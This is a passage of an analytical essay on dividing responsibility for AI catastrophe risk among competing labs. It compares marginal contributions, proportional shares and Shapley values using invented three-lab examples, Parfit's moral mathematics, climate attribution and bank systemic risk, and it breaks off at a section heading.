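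| Release | Lab | Chance afterwards | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | B | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | C | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 6 | C | 8% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 10 | A | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every release passes, and the ten together add 10 points. The marginal arithmetic is correct here, because the individual increases add up exactly to the total, as they did when A, B and C left the race one at a time. The mistake is to treat a limit on each increase as a limit on the total. Had the labs allowed no more than 5 points above the pre-AI level, the sixth release would have failed and the chance would have stopped at 7%.

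Krueger also argued that a lab can satisfy any limit on the size of a step by taking smaller steps more often. If B has a model that would add 2 points, it can release a halfway version now and the full model a month later. He added that the steps of many developers add up, so ten companies that each add 1 point in a month add 10 between them. He said he had not seen anyone propose a limit on the rate of increase. Even that would have to cover the whole industry, since a limit of 1 point a year for each lab would still let three labs add 3 points a year.

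The objection to a fixed limit is that it penalises any developer that keeps it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that standards set at one date could handicap a developer if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain them without common rules. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a standard frozen in 2023 would not reflect. In the invented series, if C alone refuses to go more than 5 points above the pre-AI level, it makes the third release but not the sixth or the ninth. If A and B take over those two turns, the chance still reaches 12%, and C has lost its place at the frontier without reducing the risk. If they keep to their own turns, there are eight releases instead of ten and the chance is 10%.

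The size of the handicap depends on the safeguard. Anthropic reports that it met the stricter standard it applied in 2025 on its own and at reasonable cost, but it expects trouble with later standards that may need government help. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so caution can also benefit a lab. The reply is therefore a weak reason to relax measures that a lab can already take at reasonable cost. It is a stronger reason to relax measures against the most capable attackers, though Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

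The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop any one lab from falling behind the rest. But the baseline would still move with the industry, and in the invented series all three labs could keep such a commitment through all ten releases. The paper on baselines asks developers to state which baseline they use, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The second request goes beyond the marginal account because it requires an estimate of total risk, which a lab doesn't have if it reports only the risk its latest model adds.

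## The average account: equal and proportional shares

The average account starts with total risk and divides it among the labs, so nobody has to imagine an industry without one of them. In the invented example, equal division gives A, B and C 11.1 points each. Any other division needs a key, meaning a number for each lab, such as its revenue, that fixes its portion. If lab i's number is k(i), then

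share of i = v(N) × k(i) / (sum of k over all the labs)

Equal division is the case where every lab has the same number.

In a race, a natural key for dividing responsibility is each lab's chance of winning and then causing a catastrophe. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning. Haste raises the winner's risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, to 40% if A or B wins and 20% if C wins.

| Lab | Chance of catastrophe if it wins | Share by chance of being the failing winner | Equal share |
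|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| B | 40% | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| C | 20% | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Sum | | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Both columns add up to the total risk of 33.3 points, which the marginal contributions did not.

The failing-winner key has another advantage over the marginal account. When B became twice as dangerous, A's marginal contribution fell from 8.3 points to 3.3, although A had changed nothing. With this key, A's share stays at 13.3 and B's rises to 23.3, so B bears the whole increase. Equal division would raise A's share to 14.4. The drawback of the key is that it assigns the risk to whichever developer would have the accident, so if C's entry hurries A into a mistake, A bears that risk.

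Small changes to the key matter too. If we left haste out of the key and divided the total in proportion to the labs' own dangers of 30, 30 and 10, C's share would drop from 6.7 points to 4.8, because C would carry a seventh of the risk from haste instead of a third.

### Which key?

Nobody knows how dangerous each real lab would be if it won, and people in the field probably disagree about that more than anything else. An assessor would have to use something easier to observe. Training compute, the computing power a lab uses to build its models, seems closest to the danger because it tracks how hard the lab is pushing at the frontier, though a lab can also use it for safety research. The number of users matters for harms that grow with exposure, like the bad health advice discussed earlier, but hardly at all for a system that escapes before release. Revenue partly reflects the prize that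 keeps a lab in the race. A lab's lead at the frontier might show who sets the pace, but in November 2026 Anthropic's lead on one index disappeared one setting below the maximum, so its share would depend on which setting the assessor picked.

These keys can give very different shares. If C had a fifth of the three labs' computing power and half their revenue, its share would be 6.7 points by compute and 16.7 by revenue. Dividing by revenue would make a careful lab that sells well look like the most dangerous of the three.

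Real companies change places as well. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*) and Anthropic's was $4.59 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*). In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's sales for the same quarter were $10 billion, according to the news site The Information (cited in Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Is Public*). If a risk had been divided between the two companies by revenue, OpenAI's portion would have fallen from 74% to 37% in about a year. Neither company's revenue measures how dangerous it is. A key based on chatbot users would presumably still put OpenAI first, since no rival has overtaken ChatGPT in popularity.

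Even the revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic records the full value of certain sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI records only its own share. Part of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from accounting.

Interested parties will also argue for the key that suits them. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said that the volume of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) is a better measure of who leads than revenue, and that OpenAI's low prices were increasing its share of tokens. He was talking about commercial success, but if blame were divided by token volume, he would have good reason to argue for revenue instead.

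Equal division avoids the argument over keys but leaves open who counts as a lab. If the assessor added seven small companies that contributed nothing to the risk, the shares of A, B and C would each fall from 11.1 points to 3.3.

### Parfit's miners

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Share-of-the-Total View and listed it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics. His argument concerns people doing good together. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform would weigh just enough to raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available to help, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone.

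If all five rescuers go to the platform, they save a hundred lives between them, so each one's share is twenty. That is more than the ten people the fifth rescuer could save elsewhere, so on the Share-of-the-Total View the fifth should join the others. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so those ten people would die needlessly.

Parfit then tries to repair the view by suggesting that the fifth rescuer subtract from his own share whatever his joining takes from the others' shares. Each of the four would have had a share of 25 lives without him and has 20 with him, so his joining takes 20 lives in total from their shares. Subtracting that from his own share of 20 leaves zero, so he rightly goes to save the ten.

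The repaired view fails in a second rescue. Only four people can reach the platform, all four are needed to save a hundred lives, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the hundred lives is 25, and joining would not reduce anyone else's share, so the view tells him to save the fifty, and the hundred die. The view needs another correction, which adds any increase he causes in the others' shares. If he joins, each of the other three gains a share of 25 lives, so his total is 25 plus 75, or a hundred. The view now gives the right answer, but the same calculation credits each of the others with a hundred, so four people have each saved the same hundred lives. Parfit remarks that this is no longer a version of the Share-of-the-Total View. He replaces it with the simpler rule that the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people are benefited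 most, which is marginal reasoning applied to acts.

The same corrections turn a lab's average share into its marginal contribution. C's equal share is 11.1 points. Without C, the total would be 35 points, and A and B would have 17.5 each. C's presence therefore lowers each of their shares by 6.4 points, or 12.8 in total. Subtracting 12.8 from 11.1 gives minus 1.7, which is C's marginal contribution. This works for every lab and with any key, as long as the shares add up to the total both with and without the lab. The shares can't be kept as they are and also be made a reliable guide to what a lab should do.

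For labs, the mistake is to leave when they should stay, as C's directors would if they closed C to be rid of its share and so raised the risk. The error can be much larger in a crowded race. In the example of three developers who each had an 80% chance of building a lethal system, the total risk was 89.28%, so each has an equal share of 29.8 points. Suppose one of them could, by staying in business, pay for research that would cut the total by 10 points. Judged by shares, it should leave, since 29.8 is more than 10. But leaving would remove only 2.88 points and forgo the 10-point cut.

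Parfit's second rescue also has a counterpart, in which counting shares makes cooperation look less valuable than it is. Suppose that a joint pause by A, B and C would cut the total risk by 18 points, but only if all three took part, and that C could instead spend the same effort on its own project, which would cut the risk by 10. C's equal share of the pause's benefit is 6 points, so the project looks better. But if C chose the project, the total risk would fall by 10 points instead of 18.

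A defender of average shares can fairly reply that Parfit was asking what someone should do next, and that people often assign shares for other purposes. If all five rescuers had gone to the platform and the mining company wanted to reward them, it would be sensible to give each a fifth. Under the marginal account each would get nothing, because the other four would have managed alone. Parfit also did not think that making no difference excuses everyone. In 1984 he held that an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people, though he withdrew this in a draft, *What We Together Do* (1988).

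The average account works best for dividing a risk that already exists. When a single chance event decides the outcome for all three of those developers, the total risk is 72% and each developer's marginal contribution is zero. Equal shares assign 24 points to each, which accounts for the whole risk. Equal division also needs very little information. People who cannot agree whether the risk is 5% or 50% can still agree that each of three labs bears a third of it.

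### Greenhouse gases

People have divided responsibility in this way most often for climate change. According to *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), public debate usually treats a country's or firm's cumulative emissions as its responsibility for past warming. Some writers divide the duty to cut future emissions according to population or economic output. Courts have used a similar rule, market-share liability, to divide damages when nobody could tell which maker's product had injured whom.

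A group's share also depends on how the group is defined. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* puts the developed countries' share of emissions since 1850 at about half if "developed" means the countries on the longer of two lists in the UN climate convention, and at less than 40% if it means the 23 on the shorter list.

The proportional method has a physical justification for carbon dioxide. Warming rises linearly with cumulative emissions, so a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it and however much others have emitted. Methane is different, as Wheatley (2025) explains in *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*. It lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere, and each extra tonne traps less heat when the air already contains a lot of methane. Quilcaille, Callahan and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Navigating Source Attribution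 Methods for Linking Individual Actors to Climate Change* that shares of cumulative emissions are simple but deal poorly with gases other than carbon dioxide, delays in the climate system and effects that are not proportional to their causes.

Wheatley used a simple climate model to compare ways of dividing the warming from 1851 to 2022 among fourteen groups of countries, with international aviation and shipping as a fifteenth. The usual method, which is the marginal account, is to remove one group's emissions, run the model again and count the difference. The shares calculated this way summed to about 3.2%, or 0.023°C, less than the total warming. Calculating each group's share as if nobody else had emitted anything gave a sum above the total, while the Shapley values summed to it exactly.

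Some researchers have corrected the 3.2% shortfall by scaling up every country's figure until the sum is right. Wheatley objects that the missing warming is equivalent to about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted, and that it is not spread evenly across countries. The marginal method understated the warming caused by methane by about 20%, so the figures for New Zealand, Ireland and Uruguay, whose emissions include a lot of methane, were 8 to 14% too low.

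Scaling up marginal contributions to match the total is itself an average account, since it divides the total in proportion to those contributions. In the invented example, they add up to 15 points out of 33.3, so we would have to multiply each by 2.2, which gives A and B 18.5 points each and C minus 3.7. This correction was small for the climate, but here it would more than double every figure. The climate is a favourable case for average shares because most of the warming comes from a gas whose effects nearly add up. The effects of racing labs don't, because the labs reduce each other's chances of winning and push each other to hurry.

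Scientists have also started to attribute climate harms to companies. In *Systematic Attribution of Heatwaves to the Emissions of Carbon Majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2026) assign portions of the risk and intensity of heatwaves to large fossil-fuel and cement producers. This is closer to the problem of AI labs than dividing responsibility among countries is, because it concerns the probability of a disaster and a short list of firms. But the climate researchers can start from records of each producer's emissions, and there is no comparable record of how much danger each lab has produced.

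### No credit for lowering the risk

Wheatley's results give one emitter, aviation and shipping combined, a negative share of −0.01 ± 0.01°C, mainly because ships burned fuel that released a great deal of sulphur dioxide, which cools the climate. The figure is small and could well be zero. But a division by cumulative carbon dioxide would have given a positive share, because ships emit carbon dioxide too.

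The same limit applies to the labs. If we divide a positive total in proportion to numbers that are never negative, such as compute, revenue, users or the chance of being the failing winner, no share can be negative. A lab could get a negative share only if the key could be negative, as the scaled-up marginal contributions were for C, and then someone must again work out what the industry would be like without that lab.

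This matters most for a lab whose main effect is on its rivals. Suppose C's example made A and B more careful, lowering their own dangers from 30% to 20%, and that these would return to 30% if C closed. The total risk would be 26.7% with C and 35% without it, so C would lower it by 8.3 percentage points. Under the failing-winner key, A and B would have 10 points each and C would still have 6.7. Because the total had shrunk, C's share would rise from a fifth to a quarter.

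## The Shapley account: averaging over every order of entry

The marginal account left 18.3 points of the hypothetical labs' risk unassigned, and the average account gave C no credit for lowering the risk. The Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging what a lab adds to the risk over every order in which the labs could enter. Each addition is measured against the labs already present, so it can be negative. In any one order, the additions take the risk from zero to the total, so the labs' averages also sum to the total.

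### The six orders

The table lists how much each lab changes the risk in each of the six orders. In the order A, C, B, for instance, A raises the risk from 0% to 30%, C lowers it to 25%, and B raises it to 33.3%.

| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 5 | −1.7 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 8.3 | −5 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 30 | −1.7 |
| B, C, A | 8.3 | 30 | −5 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 8.3 | 10 |
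| C, B, A | 8.3 | 15 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.1 | 16.1 | 1.1 |

The three averages sum to 33.3 points, the total risk. C lowers the risk in four of the six orders, and its value is positive only because it adds 10 points in the two orders where it comes first. A's value is nearly twice its marginal contribution of 8.3 points, which counts only what A adds when it comes last.

Listing the orders soon becomes tedious, since five labs have 120 of them. The formula that Sobolev gives in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, groups together the orders in which a lab makes the same contribution. For lab i it is

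value of i = sum, over every coalition S that contains i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of labs in the race and s is the number in coalition S. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the given number (3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1). The first bracket is the proportion of entry orders in which exactly the other members of S come before i. Those members can enter in (s − 1)! orders, the labs after i can enter in (n − s)! orders, and there are n! orders in total. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins the other members of S.

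With three labs, the first bracket is 1/3 when S contains i alone, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for the full set. C's value is therefore

(1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × −5) + (1/6 × −5) + (1/3 × −1.7) = 1.1

### Four conditions

Many other rules would divide 33.3 points among three labs. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Hart (1990) sets out in *Advances in Value Theory*.

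Efficiency means that the values add up to the total. The marginal account fails this condition.

Symmetry means that players who affect every coalition in the same way have equal values. A and B are equally dangerous and meet this condition, so they must have the same value even if A entered the race years earlier.

The third condition is that a null player, one that adds nothing to any coalition, has a value of zero. Equal division fails this condition. When an assessor added seven harmless companies to the list, each received a tenth of the risk.

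Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two. The invented risk function is the sum of the winner's own danger and the risk from haste, so we can work out C's value for each part separately. Its value for the winner's danger is minus 2.2 points, since C usually takes chances of winning away from more dangerous labs. Haste accounts for 10 points in total, and since every lab contributes to it equally, C's share is 3.3. The two parts sum to 1.1. A and B each have 12.8 points from the winner's danger and the same 3.3 from haste.

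Additivity is probably the least obvious of the four as a requirement of fairness. Hart reports a 1985 result by Young that one condition can replace both additivity and the null-player condition. This condition is that a player's value must depend only on what that player adds to each coalition. Division by revenue fails it because C's revenue could double without changing any figure in the risk table.

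Under Young's condition, a lab's Shapley value can still change when its rivals' behaviour does. In the earlier case where B became twice as dangerous, A's value falls from 16.1 points to 11.9, because in some orders A now takes chances of winning from a much more dangerous lab. C's value falls from 1.1 to minus 3.1 for the same reason. B's rises by 18.3 points, more than the 10-point increase in total risk. The marginal account also lowers A's figure, while the failing-winner key leaves it unchanged.

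Hart also describes another way to get the same numbers, which he found with Mas-Colell and which shows how close the Shapley value is to the marginal account. It assigns each coalition a number called its potential. A single lab's potential is the risk it poses alone. For a larger coalition, we remove each member in turn, add up the potentials of the smaller coalitions that remain, add the larger coalition's own risk, and divide by its number of members. For A and B together this gives (35 + 30 + 30) / 2, or 47.5. The potential is 32.5 for A and C, 32.5 for B and C, and 48.6 for all three labs.

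A lab's Shapley value is the fall in potential when that lab leaves the full set. When C leaves, the potential falls by 1.1, from 48.6 to 47.5. When A leaves, it falls by 16.1, to 32.5. These are also marginal contributions, but to the potential, which Hart and Mas-Colell defined so that the contributions would always sum to the total.

### Replaceable labs and null players

A null player adds nothing in any order of entry. A replaceable lab can have a marginal contribution of zero when the other labs are already there, but it is not a null player, because it would have added risk if it had entered first.

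*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) illustrates this with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each invented it at about the same time, so the world would still have had it without one of them. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of zero, but a Shapley value of half the total. Sempere also imagined ten people who all replicate GPT-2, a language model made by OpenAI, and release it freely. The first release does all the damage, a loss of 10 million units of welfare. Each person could correctly say that the other nine would have caused it anyway, yet each has a Shapley value of minus 1 million, because each comes first in a tenth of the possible orders of release.

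When labs are identical, each lab's Shapley value is an equal share of the total risk, because symmetry makes the values the same and efficiency makes them sum to the total. We can therefore calculate it without knowing what the risk would be with fewer labs. In Gan's model, the total risk with five identical labs is 81%, so each lab's Shapley value is 16.2 percentage points, even though its marginal contribution is about zero.

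The next example has five labs, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, so the total risk is 41.0%. A new lab adds less to the total risk when there are already more labs, since its accident matters only if no other lab has caused a catastrophe.

| Place in the order | Risk before it enters | Risk afterwards | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
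| First | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| Second | 10% | 19% | 9 |
| Third | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 |
| Fourth | 27.1% | 34.4% | 7.3 |
| Fifth | 34.4% | 41.0% | 6.6 |

Each lab's marginal contribution is 6.6 points, because on the marginal account every lab stands in the last row. The five contributions sum to 32.8, which leaves 8.1 points unassigned. Each lab's Shapley value is the average of the last column, 8.2 points, or a fifth of the total. Vasco Grilo derived the general rule in a comment on David Manheim's post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Without the costs that he also included, n players who each have an independent chance p have a Shapley value of

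[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / n

The choice between the two accounts matters much more when the individual risks are large. If each lab's risk is 1%, its marginal contribution is 0.96 percentage points and its Shapley value is 0.98. If each lab's risk is 80%, the figures are 0.13 and 20 percentage points.

A lab can still appeal to a replacement that isn't on the list. Suppose that a successor with a 30% danger would replace any lab that stayed out. If A, B and C all stayed out, their successors would race instead and the risk would be 40%. A or B entering would then change nothing, whatever the order, because each would only displace a successor exactly like itself. Both would be null players with values of zero, and C's value would be minus 6.7, the same as its marginal contribution in that case. The values would sum to minus 6.7 rather than 33.3, because the three labs have jointly lowered the risk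 from 40% to 33.3%. A replaceable lab has a share only if the companies that would have replaced it are also players, or if we assume that nobody outside the list would have stepped in.

Including potential replacements also has an odd result. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. If it had not, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, money it could not have used for anything else. The foundation's Shapley value is $750,000 and the department's is $250,000, so the department gets a quarter of the credit for nets it did not pay for. In the same way, a company that was never founded, but would have been if A had closed, would bear part of A's risk.

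### Who counts as a player

The list of players also matters when everyone on it is real. Suppose an assessor treats A and B as one player, perhaps because they belong to the same parent company. The risk table is unchanged, but there are now only two orders. C either comes first and adds 10 points, or comes last and takes away 1.7, so its value rises from 1.1 points to 4.2. The combined player has 29.2, less than the 32.2 that A and B had between them. (A real merger would also remove a competitor and so lower the risk from haste, which is a separate effect.)

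C could benefit from the opposite treatment. If the assessor counted its research staff and its commercial staff as two players, and C could not exist without both, C would enter only when the second group arrived. Both groups would come before A and B in a sixth of the orders, whereas C as a single player came first in a third of them. The groups' joint value would be minus 0.8, so C would be counted as reducing the risk instead of adding to it, solely because the assessor had treated it as two players.

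Sempere found the same sensitivity in an example about vaccination. An Indian state vaccinates 3 million people by itself, and reminders from a charity bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one player, the charity's value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value is about 45,000.

Labs also depend on companies that train no models. Suppose that A, B and C all buy their chips from one maker and could build nothing without it. If the chip maker is a fourth player and any coalition without it creates no risk, the values are as follows.

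| Player | Value with three players | Value with the chip maker included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1 | 6.3 |
| B | 16.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Chip maker | – | 21.3 |

The chip maker has nearly two thirds of the total because it is indispensable and no single lab is. Sempere's example of a job vacancy works the same way. If a post would produce 100 units of value and three equally good people apply, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3. Investors would generally get a smaller share than the chip maker, since one fund can usually replace another.

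It is less clear how to treat governments. If a government's absence means having no regulator at all, the risk might well be higher without it, and the government would have a negative value however little it had done. If the comparison is with a government that regulated the labs properly, the actual one might have added a great deal of risk. This is the baseline problem again, and it affects the Shapley value of every player on the list.

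Toby Ord suggested, and Manheim agreed in the comments on Manheim's post, that the Shapley value applies when the other agents' decisions are still "live". If A and B have already committed to the race whatever happens, C is the only player. A single player's Shapley value is its marginal contribution, so C's is minus 1.7. But this gives A and B an advantage, because the first to declare that nothing will stop them are no longer counted as players.

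### The order of entry

The Shapley account averages over every order of entry, and C comes first in a third of them, although in the example C joined a race that A and B had started. If we count only the orders in which C comes last, C's value is minus 1.7, again the marginal figure. A and B then have 17.5 points each, and the sum is still 33.3. If A entered before B, the historical order alone would give A 30 points and B 5.

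Using the actual order of entry makes a lab's share depend on timing as much as on conduct, though it may seem more realistic. B is as dangerous as A but would be assigned a sixth as much risk because it arrived second. Sempere objects that people could exploit this. In his example, a donor called Alice waits until Bob has paid half the cost of a project, then pays the rest and claims the entire benefit, because the project would have failed without her. When the players do harm, a latecomer to a crowded field can claim to have added little.

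Restricting the orders preserves three of the four conditions but gives up symmetry, since two identical labs could then have different values. Hart mentions a family of weighted Shapley values that also drop symmetry, so the choice has precedent in game theory. The argument for weighting all orders equally is that the values are meant to describe what the labs are like and what they do together, regardless of who happened to come first. But some orders may be irrelevant. C's founders never had the option of starting the race, so what would have happened with C alone may have little to do with their actual decision.

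### Worlds nobody has observed

The table for three labs has seven rows in which at least one lab exists. A table for five labs would have 31, and one for ten would have 1,023. Sempere warns that calculating the Shapley value exactly takes too much computing when there are many players, so people estimate it from a sample of coalitions. A computer could easily do the arithmetic for ten labs, but it would be hard to find the thousand or so probabilities needed, because all but one would be for industries that never existed.

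The marginal account also requires an imaginary world, but only one for each lab, and that world differs from ours by one company. The Shapley value gives a third of the weight in C's case to a world in which C is alone, which is as far from the actual industry as any row in the table. C's value therefore depends heavily on the invented 10% risk in that row. If the risk with C alone were 6.7%, C's value would be zero. If a careful lab without rivals would not build dangerous systems at all, the risk in that row would be zero, and C's value would be minus 2.2. C's marginal contribution would not change in either case.

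An error that scales every figure in the table equally doesn't change the labs' shares. If every figure were halved, every Shapley value would halve too, and C would still have a thirtieth of the total. Two assessors could therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree on how to divide the responsibility, provided they agreed on the ratios between the rows. That agreement would probably be hard to reach, since the ratios depend on how much haste matters and how much safer the careful lab is.

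Wheatley could calculate Shapley values for greenhouse gases because a climate model can be run with any group of countries left out. Nobody has a comparable model of the AI industry that has been tested against measurements.

### From games to credit and blame

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper introduced the value as a numerical measure of what it is worth to play a game, as Roth describes it in *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, and not as a way to assign blame. Hart similarly treats it as an advance estimate of what a player can expect to receive. In 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik applied it to voting (the paper is reprinted in Roth's *The Shapley Value*). A voter's value is the proportion of orders in which that voter's arrival turns a losing side into a winning one. Using the same number for responsibility changes its meaning from what players can expect to get to how much they have brought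 about, and the four conditions do not by themselves justify the change.

Sempere made the case for this use within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and described his own attitude as "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". His main argument was that the Shapley value helps donors cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they could fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each could separately fund a $1,000 project that produces 10. If both fund the joint project, each can claim a marginal contribution of 15, since it needs both donations. Donors who try to maximise their own marginal contribution will therefore choose it, and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising those leads to the better outcome.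 By 2020 Sempere's enthusiasm had cooled somewhat, partly in response to critics who thought the Shapley value a poor guide when other people have already made their choices.

Manheim's example was the Covid-19 vaccines. Three Western vaccines won approval in December 2020, so each one seems to have made little difference given the other two. Estimating each team's contribution beforehand only partly solves the problem. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. These chances sum to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. The Shapley value assigns each team a third of the 87.5%, or about 29.2 percentage points. Manheim called it the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases.

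Manheim gave up that position in the comments. One commenter argued that Shapley values are a way to assign credit, not to choose which project a donor should fund. Manheim replied that they were "the wrong tool" and that he had edited his post accordingly, though he still thought that donors often misjudge how other donors will respond to them. His concession was about decisions, and the commenter did not object to using Shapley values to divide credit afterwards.

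The closest analogue to dividing catastrophic risk among AI labs is probably dividing systemic risk, the risk that the whole financial system fails, among banks. Bernardi, Maruotti and Petrella (2018), in *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence*, start from a standard measure of how large the system's losses could become when one bank is in distress. They extend it to several banks in distress at once, because banks tend to get into trouble together. Under the standard measure, the banks' individual contributions do not sum to the total. Bernardi and colleagues consider this misleading for policy, so they use Shapley values, which do sum to the total. They credit Tarashev and colleagues, and Cao, with using the method for systemic risk earlier.

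Bernardi and colleagues applied it to five large US banks. The banks' shares of the risk varied over time, and both their sizes and their ranking changed dramatically in periods of financial instability. The ranking also differed slightly between two versions of the risk measure. A bank's share one year would therefore be a poor guide to its share in a crisis. The comparison with AI has a more basic limit, because Bernardi and colleagues could use stock prices to estimate how the banks' losses move together. The labs' stock prices, where they have any, reflect what investors expect to earn, and no lab has yet caused a catastrophe from which anyone could estimate the rest of the table.

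Other researchers have used the Shapley value to divide the proceeds of AI. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) proposes a way to pay the owners of documents that AI search engines summarise. In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, Mulligan (2026) announced a paper on what AI companies deserve to earn. He separates what developers contribute to their models, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to its tasks), from what others contribute, including algorithms and publicly available training data. He concludes that the companies deserve only part of their income, plausibly a small part, and argues for taxing them.

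The same reasoning has an awkward consequence for risk. If a model can't be built without the public's data, then the public has a share in any catastrophe the model causes, and the companies' share shrinks, just as their deserved income does. Few people would accept that someone who once wrote a web page is partly to blame for a rogue AI system, because that person could not have foreseen it and made no decision about it. Those facts bear on blame, but the Shapley value doesn't account for them. Anyone who leaves the public off the list of players because of them has judged who is to blame before calculating who caused what.

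None of these works apportions the risk of an AI catastrophe among actual labs. Sempere's example of ten people replicating GPT-2 comes closest in subject, but the people and the amount of damage are hypothetical. Mulligan uses real companies, but he divides their income.

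## Whether a replaceable lab can still be responsible

The marginal and Shapley accounts disagree most about labs that others would replace. If A, B and C were each certain to cause a catastrophe, each would have a marginal contribution of zero but a Shapley value of a third of the total. More arithmetic won't settle which number is the better guide, because the dispute is about what it takes to be responsible for something. The case for zero is a short argument that any of the three labs could make:

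1. If this lab had stayed out, the catastrophe would have happened anyway.
2. An agent is responsible only for what would not have happened without it.
3. So this lab is not responsible for the catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The replacement premise (1) is a prediction about other companies, which evidence could support or refute. The difference premise (2) is a general claim about responsibility, so it would also excuse murderers and polluters whose actions made no difference to the outcome.

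### How certain replacement has to be

In practice, replacement is uncertain. If a successor as careless as A were 99% likely to appear, A's marginal contribution would fall from 8.3 percentage points to 0.083, or about one in 1,200. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, that is still about 6.7 million expected deaths.

Parfit warned against rounding such chances down to zero, because he thought no chance was too small to count when the stakes are very high. He imagined nuclear reactors with many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. If the engineers ignored every chance that small, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe.

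Saying that the catastrophe would happen "anyway" also leaves open when it would happen. If A's successor needed a year to catch up, the catastrophe might come a year later, giving everyone another year to live and researchers another year to prevent it. A lab that relies on the replacement premise therefore has to show that its rivals would do the same thing about as soon and about as badly. Most labs probably can't show this, but the replacement premise could be true of some of them, so the difference premise still matters.

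### Two shooters

In Parfit's best-known test of the difference premise, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. If either man had not fired, Parfit would still have died, so the premise implies that neither is responsible for killing him. Since nobody else fired, nobody is responsible. Most people would rather reject the premise than accept that conclusion.

Parfit's 1984 explanation appealed to sets of acts that together harm people. He illustrated it with a case he called the Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in severe pain. Parfit's principle was roughly that a person acts wrongly by joining in if the person knows that people will suffer when enough members of the group act that way, and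 believes that enough of the others will. Racing labs could meet these conditions. A lab that appeals to the replacement premise is saying that it expects enough of the others to go ahead, and on this principle that belief is part of what makes its conduct wrong.

The principle works poorly for contributions that are plainly useless. Parfit also imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. The cart holds exactly a thousand pints. If you then arrive with another pint, adding it only makes the cart overflow, and Parfit says you have no moral reason to add it, even if doing so would make you a member of the group that helps. But once you add it, the cart would still have been full without any one of the other pints. Similarly, the last lab to enter a crowded race may reasonably claim that it added nothing to the danger, but its entry allows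 each of the labs that created the danger to make the same claim.

By 1988 Parfit no longer thought that judging one person's act required an appeal to what the group does together. In his draft, your act is a fixed part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. The two shooters together act wrongly because together they could have spared their victim, though neither could have spared him alone. Parfit compared each of them to someone on the floor of a flat valley, who cannot reach higher ground by taking one step in any direction.

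He also held that only individuals can deserve blame, so it might seem that nobody is to blame for the shooting. He avoided this by distinguishing what a person ought to do given all the relevant facts from what he ought to do given what he has reason to believe. Blame depends on what he has reason to believe. A gunman can hardly be sure that another man will fire at the same moment and hit, so by firing he raises the chance of a death, and he is to blame for raising it.

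The 1988 view is much less lenient towards labs than the difference premise. A lab has the excuse only if it had good reason to be practically certain that its rivals would cause the same disaster, and if it was right to treat their conduct as fixed. That second condition is a fair assumption about a stranger with a gun, but a weaker one about a handful of companies whose executives can talk to one another.

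### Causes that make no difference

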